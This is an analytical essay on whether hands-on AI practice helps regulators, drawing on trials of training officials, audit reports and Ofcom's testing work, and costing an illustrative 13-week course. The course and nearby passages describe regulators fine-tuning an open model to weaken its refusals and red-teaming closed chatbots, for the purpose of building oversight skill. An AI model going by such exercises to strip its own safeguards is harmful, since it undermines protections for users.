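The most detailed trial, reported in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021), tested statistics training on newly selected senior officials at an academy in Pakistan. The paper calls them deputy ministers. Each year, about 200 of the 15,000 people who sit the exam win these posts. Officials were assigned by lottery to receive either a textbook on telling causes from correlations or a self-help book. Both groups watched lectures by their book's author, wrote two graded essays and discussed how to use the book in their careers.

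In the academy's regular exams four to six months later, the statistics group scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher on research methods and public policy. Its members were also willing to spend four times as much public money on a randomised trial, and half as much on data that showed only a correlation. The researchers then asked everyone to choose between a deworming programme and computer labs for schools, showed them a trial that had found long-term benefits from deworming, and asked again. In the statistics group, the share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80%. The people who switched were those who had underestimated the benefit, as one would expect if they were responding to the evidence. The researchers had suggested choosing the computer labs, so those who switched were probably not just trying to please them.

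This is good evidence that a course can change how officials use evidence. It is weaker support for hands-on work, because the course relied on reading, lectures, essays and discussion. A similar course on AI might work without GPUs.

A later trial, reported in *AI Education as State Capacity* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024), tested training in AI itself by randomly assigning senior Pakistani officials to AI workshops. The workshops affected the officials' attitudes to adopting AI and their funding for digitisation. Citizens also rated the officials' efforts more highly, especially in land disputes. Some officials were randomly assigned to receive what the researchers call "AI fairness activism" as well, which lowered their willingness to adopt AI, their funding for digitisation and their ratings from citizens. The officials' choices followed what they were taught, but none of these results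 shows that they became better at judging whether an AI system worked. Regulators should therefore be wary of courses that developers design, however practical they are.

Accuracy is easier to measure when the right answer eventually becomes known, as in forecasting. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes an experiment in which some volunteers got about 30 minutes of forecasting training and others read popular articles on the subject. The trained group forecast more accurately, by 0.56 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained forecaster did better than about 71% of the comparison group. Animated lessons worked better than static ones.

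A trial of hands-on practice could copy the design of *Courts of Tomorrow*, in which Ash, Mehmood and Goessmann randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to three groups. One group got an AI assistant and training in how to use it, another got the assistant and general training on technology and law, and the third got only the general training. In a trial with regulators, one group could practise on a model, another could take a course on the same subjects without using a model, and a third could do neither. No study has yet made the most important comparison, which is between practice and the course.

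Researchers also lack a good measure of regulation itself. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores the AI policies of seven countries and the EU as written, but does not estimate enforcement success or outcomes. Useful evidence would include how experts grade a regulator's information requests without knowing who wrote them, how many of its decisions survive appeal, and how many flawed safety claims it catches or misses.

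### What auditors have found

Audit offices have documented a shortage of AI skills in government, but this doesn't show that practice improves regulation. In 2026 GAO reported that staff cuts had left the US tax authority without enough skilled employees to support or develop new AI tools. The authority had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025 and no plan for finding the skills it needed. For a separate report on buying AI, officials told GAO that they had trouble getting data scientists to evaluate contractors' proposals and understanding AI costs. In Britain, 70% of the government bodies that answered a National Audit Office survey published in 2024 called skills a barrier to adopting AI.

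These reports mostly cover agencies that use or buy AI, and most of the problems in them are as good a reason to hire a specialist as to train existing staff. The trouble with costs may be an exception, because an official who has rented a chip and paid for an agent's failed runs is much more likely to spot an implausible price quote.

### Ofcom's experiments

Ofcom has the staff for technical work. It reported having more than 100 technology experts, about 60 of them in AI (Ofcom, 2025), so it may well have more AI specialists than the European AI Office's safety unit has people. Some of Ofcom's experts have built AI tools, including software that estimates a person's age from an image and an application that adds invisible watermarks to images.

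Ofcom's clearest published experiment tested software that detects hate speech. For *Evaluation in Online Safety*, staff ran two common classifiers on social media comments already labelled for hate speech and its targets, to find out how often the classifiers were wrong and whether the errors were random. Such errors matter because a platform might claim that a new safety measure had reduced hate speech when its classifier was simply missing it. Ofcom (2024) concluded that performance can vary substantially and that a widely used classifier may do poorly on some data. It advised researchers to say which classifier they used and how well it performed. The experiment gave Ofcom a better question to ask, but it led to advice for researchers and not to a new rule or a case.

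The link between experiment and decision is looser with language models. In 2024, Ofcom's *Red teaming for GenAI harms* discussed attacking models with prompts as a way for online services to protect users. Ofcom's later draft guidance on the safety of women and girls recommended red-teaming as good practice. It is unclear whether Ofcom's own staff had attacked any models by then.

Ofcom has since planned to question chatbots. Its *Transparency notice* (2026) announced that researchers would open accounts on services including ChatGPT and Grok, posing as teenagers and as adults, and record how the chatbots responded. Ofcom expected to finish by the end of 2026 and publish its findings soon after. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* on wider platform research describes a second project, in which staff send queries to generative AI services through paid APIs to see whether they produce content harmful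 to children. The results are meant to feed into a report that the Online Safety Act requires, which is the most direct link between an experiment and an official output in Ofcom's record. Both projects involve only prompting, so they don't show what staff would gain from training a model or changing its weights.

A decision by Ofcom complicates the idea that people who run tests will demand more of them. Ofcom had to advise the government on accuracy standards for software that detects terrorist material and child sexual abuse. In its consultation, Ofcom proposed an audit of each product's technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability, and asked whether to add independent performance tests. It chose the audit alone. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom rejected mandatory independent testing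 for now because of legal, technical and cost concerns. Staff who have tested classifiers may know better than most how hard a fair test would be, so practice could have influenced the decision in either direction, and Ofcom's published reasons don't show which.

Other regulators have people who could do similar work. The FDA runs its own laboratories for medical devices, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has a data and technology unit, and the FTC set up an Office of Technology in 2023. It is unclear whether staff at these agencies, or at the Information Commissioner's Office, have trained or attacked a language model with results that changed a case.

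### From practice to better decisions

The argument for practice is that it builds skill, that skilled officials ask developers better questions, and that better questions lead to better decisions. Each step is plausible, but each will fail for some officials. If each step works for 70% of the officials who reach it (an invented figure), only about a third of those who take a course will make better decisions.

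Officials may not gain much skill from practice if the instructor fixes every error or the instructions work the first time. Practice can also make them overconfident. An official who removes the refusals from ten small models in an afternoon may conclude that all safeguards are worthless, including a closed product's filters. The best protection against this is to have officials write down a prediction about a stronger system and then test it, because people tend to remember being wrong in front of colleagues.

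What staff learn also goes out of date. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, shows that AI rules in several countries assumed that bigger pre-training runs were the main source of new abilities. Developers then began to get large gains from models that do more computing while answering. Anyone who took a course in 2023 would probably have learned the old assumption as fact. Habits such as running a baseline, or reading the answers a program marked as successes, should last longer than knowledge of any particular method. Ballesteros (2025), in *Learning as infrastructure*, argues that governments have to learn continuously to govern AI. A regulator could start with two refresher days a year, which would cost $1,600 per person at the $100 an hour used earlier.

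The skills staff gain from practice may never reach the people who need them. Ofcom's AI experts work in its data and technology teams, while lawyers and case officers elsewhere often draft the questions in an investigation. If only the engineers practise, the questions may stay the same. Better questions also do little for a regulator with no power to demand answers, although it can at least say publicly what the developer declined to explain.

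A regulator may still make a poor decision after getting a good answer from a test. The law may not allow the remedy that the evidence supports, or the deadline may pass before anyone can repeat the test. Senior staff may also overrule the official who ran it. They are sometimes right to do so, because someone who has spent three months on refusal rates may give them too much weight relative to consumer complaints.

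Trained staff may also leave for an AI company, which can usually pay far more. This risk is serious for engineers but smaller for case officers, because a few weeks of practice won't qualify a lawyer for a research job at OpenAI. That is a reason to give the short courses to case officers, and to require engineers to leave their code, logs and notes on failed runs with the regulator.

### Five other ways to get the expertise

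A regulator can gain some or all of this expertise without running its own exercises. The costs below assume $100 an hour for staff and leave out travel, overheads and profit.

| Route | What officials learn | Example cost | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment to an AI institute | How specialists design tests and why they abandon some | $104,000 for six months | High, as long as the institute doesn't depend on developers' goodwill |
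| Hired specialist | Little, unless they work side by side | $210,000 a year | High, apart from past or future ties to industry |
| Commissioned test | How to specify a test and read a report | $35,000 for two engineers for a month | Depends on the contractor's other clients |
| Paid use of a closed model | How the product treats customers | $4,500, including a week of one person's time | The developer can see the tests and close the account |
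| Supervised access at a developer | How the real system and its safeguards work | $16,000 for two people for two weeks | Low, unless the law lets the regulator set the conditions |

People who favour secondments can point out that six months among experienced testers teaches far more than one day a week among beginners. The official sees real deadlines and mistakes, and comes back with colleagues to call when a case goes wrong. But the regulator loses that person for half a year. Ofcom also hosts academics, including one who joined for 12 months in February 2025, and has arranged joint PhD projects with the universities of Manchester and Sheffield. Visitors leave too, so a permanent member of staff needs to work with them every week.

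The best argument for hiring specialists is division of labour, as when courts leave DNA tests to experts rather than judges. A good engineer can start checking developers' claims in the first week, and would do it better than a team of lawyers could after any course. This is probably the strongest of the five alternatives, and a regulator that can afford only one thing should hire the engineer. It would still need case officers who can tell when the engineer has answered a different question from the one in the case.

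A regulator that commissions a test gets a team that does this work all year. The results can also be more persuasive in a dispute, since the contractor has no stake in winning the case. As with the AI Office's contracts, the regulator should insist on complete logs.

A regulator that pays to use a closed model can test the same product the public uses. An experiment on downloaded weights would be a poor substitute for Ofcom's fictional accounts in finding out whether a chatbot gives a 13-year-old dangerous advice. Paid use is also cheap enough to repeat whenever the product changes, but the regulator cannot turn the filters off.

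Only the developer can show officials the unfiltered model, the filters and the people who decide when to stop testing. Two weeks of supervised access there probably teach more about a frontier system than a year with small models, as supporters of such access would argue. But the company chooses what visitors see, and some earlier practice makes it easier for officials to ask for what they haven't been shown.

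Practice therefore works best as a supplement. A sensible regulator would hire one or two specialists, test closed products through ordinary accounts, and give its case officers enough first-hand experience to use what the specialists tell them.

### An illustrative programme for ten officials

The following programme is an illustration, and no regulator is known to have run it. Five case officers, two lawyers and three analysts at a consumer regulator spend one day a week on the programme for 13 weeks. They work in pairs, and the one who programs less does the typing. Before they start, the agency has already approved the rented chips and an open model whose licence allows attacks.

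| Week | Exercise | Hours per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take the first test of judgement; agree rules on harmful text, isolation and records | 8 |
| 2–3 | Run an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 fraud requests; mark the answers separately and compare | 16 |
| 4–5 | Fine-tune the model to answer refund questions; reword the test and see how far the score moves | 16 |
| 6–8 | Fine-tune a copy to weaken its refusals, in 40 runs; check what ability is left | 24 |
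| 9 | Try to reproduce one figure from a developer's published report | 8 |
| 10–11 | Predict how the best prompts will do on a closed chatbot, then try them through a paid account | 16 |
| 12 | Write an information request to a developer; defend a finding before colleagues playing its lawyers | 8 |
| 13 | Take the second test; discuss what went wrong | 8 |

The test of judgement takes half a day. Each official reads 20 short claims of the kind developers make, such as "this model still refuses 90% of fraud requests after training on 500 harmless examples", and gives the probability that each is true. The organisers run the experiments beforehand, so they know the answers. About half the claims should be false. The score is:

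average of (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false, and lower scores are better. Someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25, while saying 90% for a claim that turns out to be false adds 0.81 to the sum. Four of the claims should be about closed products, and the only clue officials get for these should be a small open model's result. Officials who become more certain about those four without becoming more accurate have gained false confidence.

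Each official also reads part of a safety report, writes five questions for the developer, and decides whether to accept the developer's claim, ask for more evidence or commission a test. Two outside specialists mark the questions and decisions without knowing who wrote them or when. The programme needs two versions of the whole test, and half the officials should take each version first in case one is easier.

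Participants' scores could rise because they have seen that kind of test before. The regulator should find 20 volunteers, draw lots for the ten places, and have the other ten take both tests while doing their normal jobs. This comparison would show whether the programme improves scores more than no training does. To learn whether practice works better than reading, the other ten would have to spend the same 13 days on reports and briefings, which would add almost $100,000 in staff time.

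| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten officials, 13 days each | 1,040 hours | $104,000 |
| Instructor, half-time | 260 hours | $26,000 |
| Writing and marking the tests | 160 hours | $16,000 |
| Comparison group's time for the tests | 80 hours | $8,000 |
| H100s for the exercises and for checking the claims | 520 GPU-hours | $2,200 |
| Closed models | Allowance | $500 |
| Total | | About $157,000 |

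Computing makes up less than 2% of the total, so free access to a public machine would hardly change the decision to run the programme.

If one regulator runs the programme with ten people in each group, an effect as large as the one in the forecasting experiment could easily be luck. Detecting an effect of that size four times out of five would take about 50 people in each group, so five regulators would have to run the programme together and pool their scores. Another test six months later would show how much the officials had forgotten. If the pooled scores barely changed, each regulator could spend next year's $157,000 on a specialist instead, which would cover about nine months' pay.
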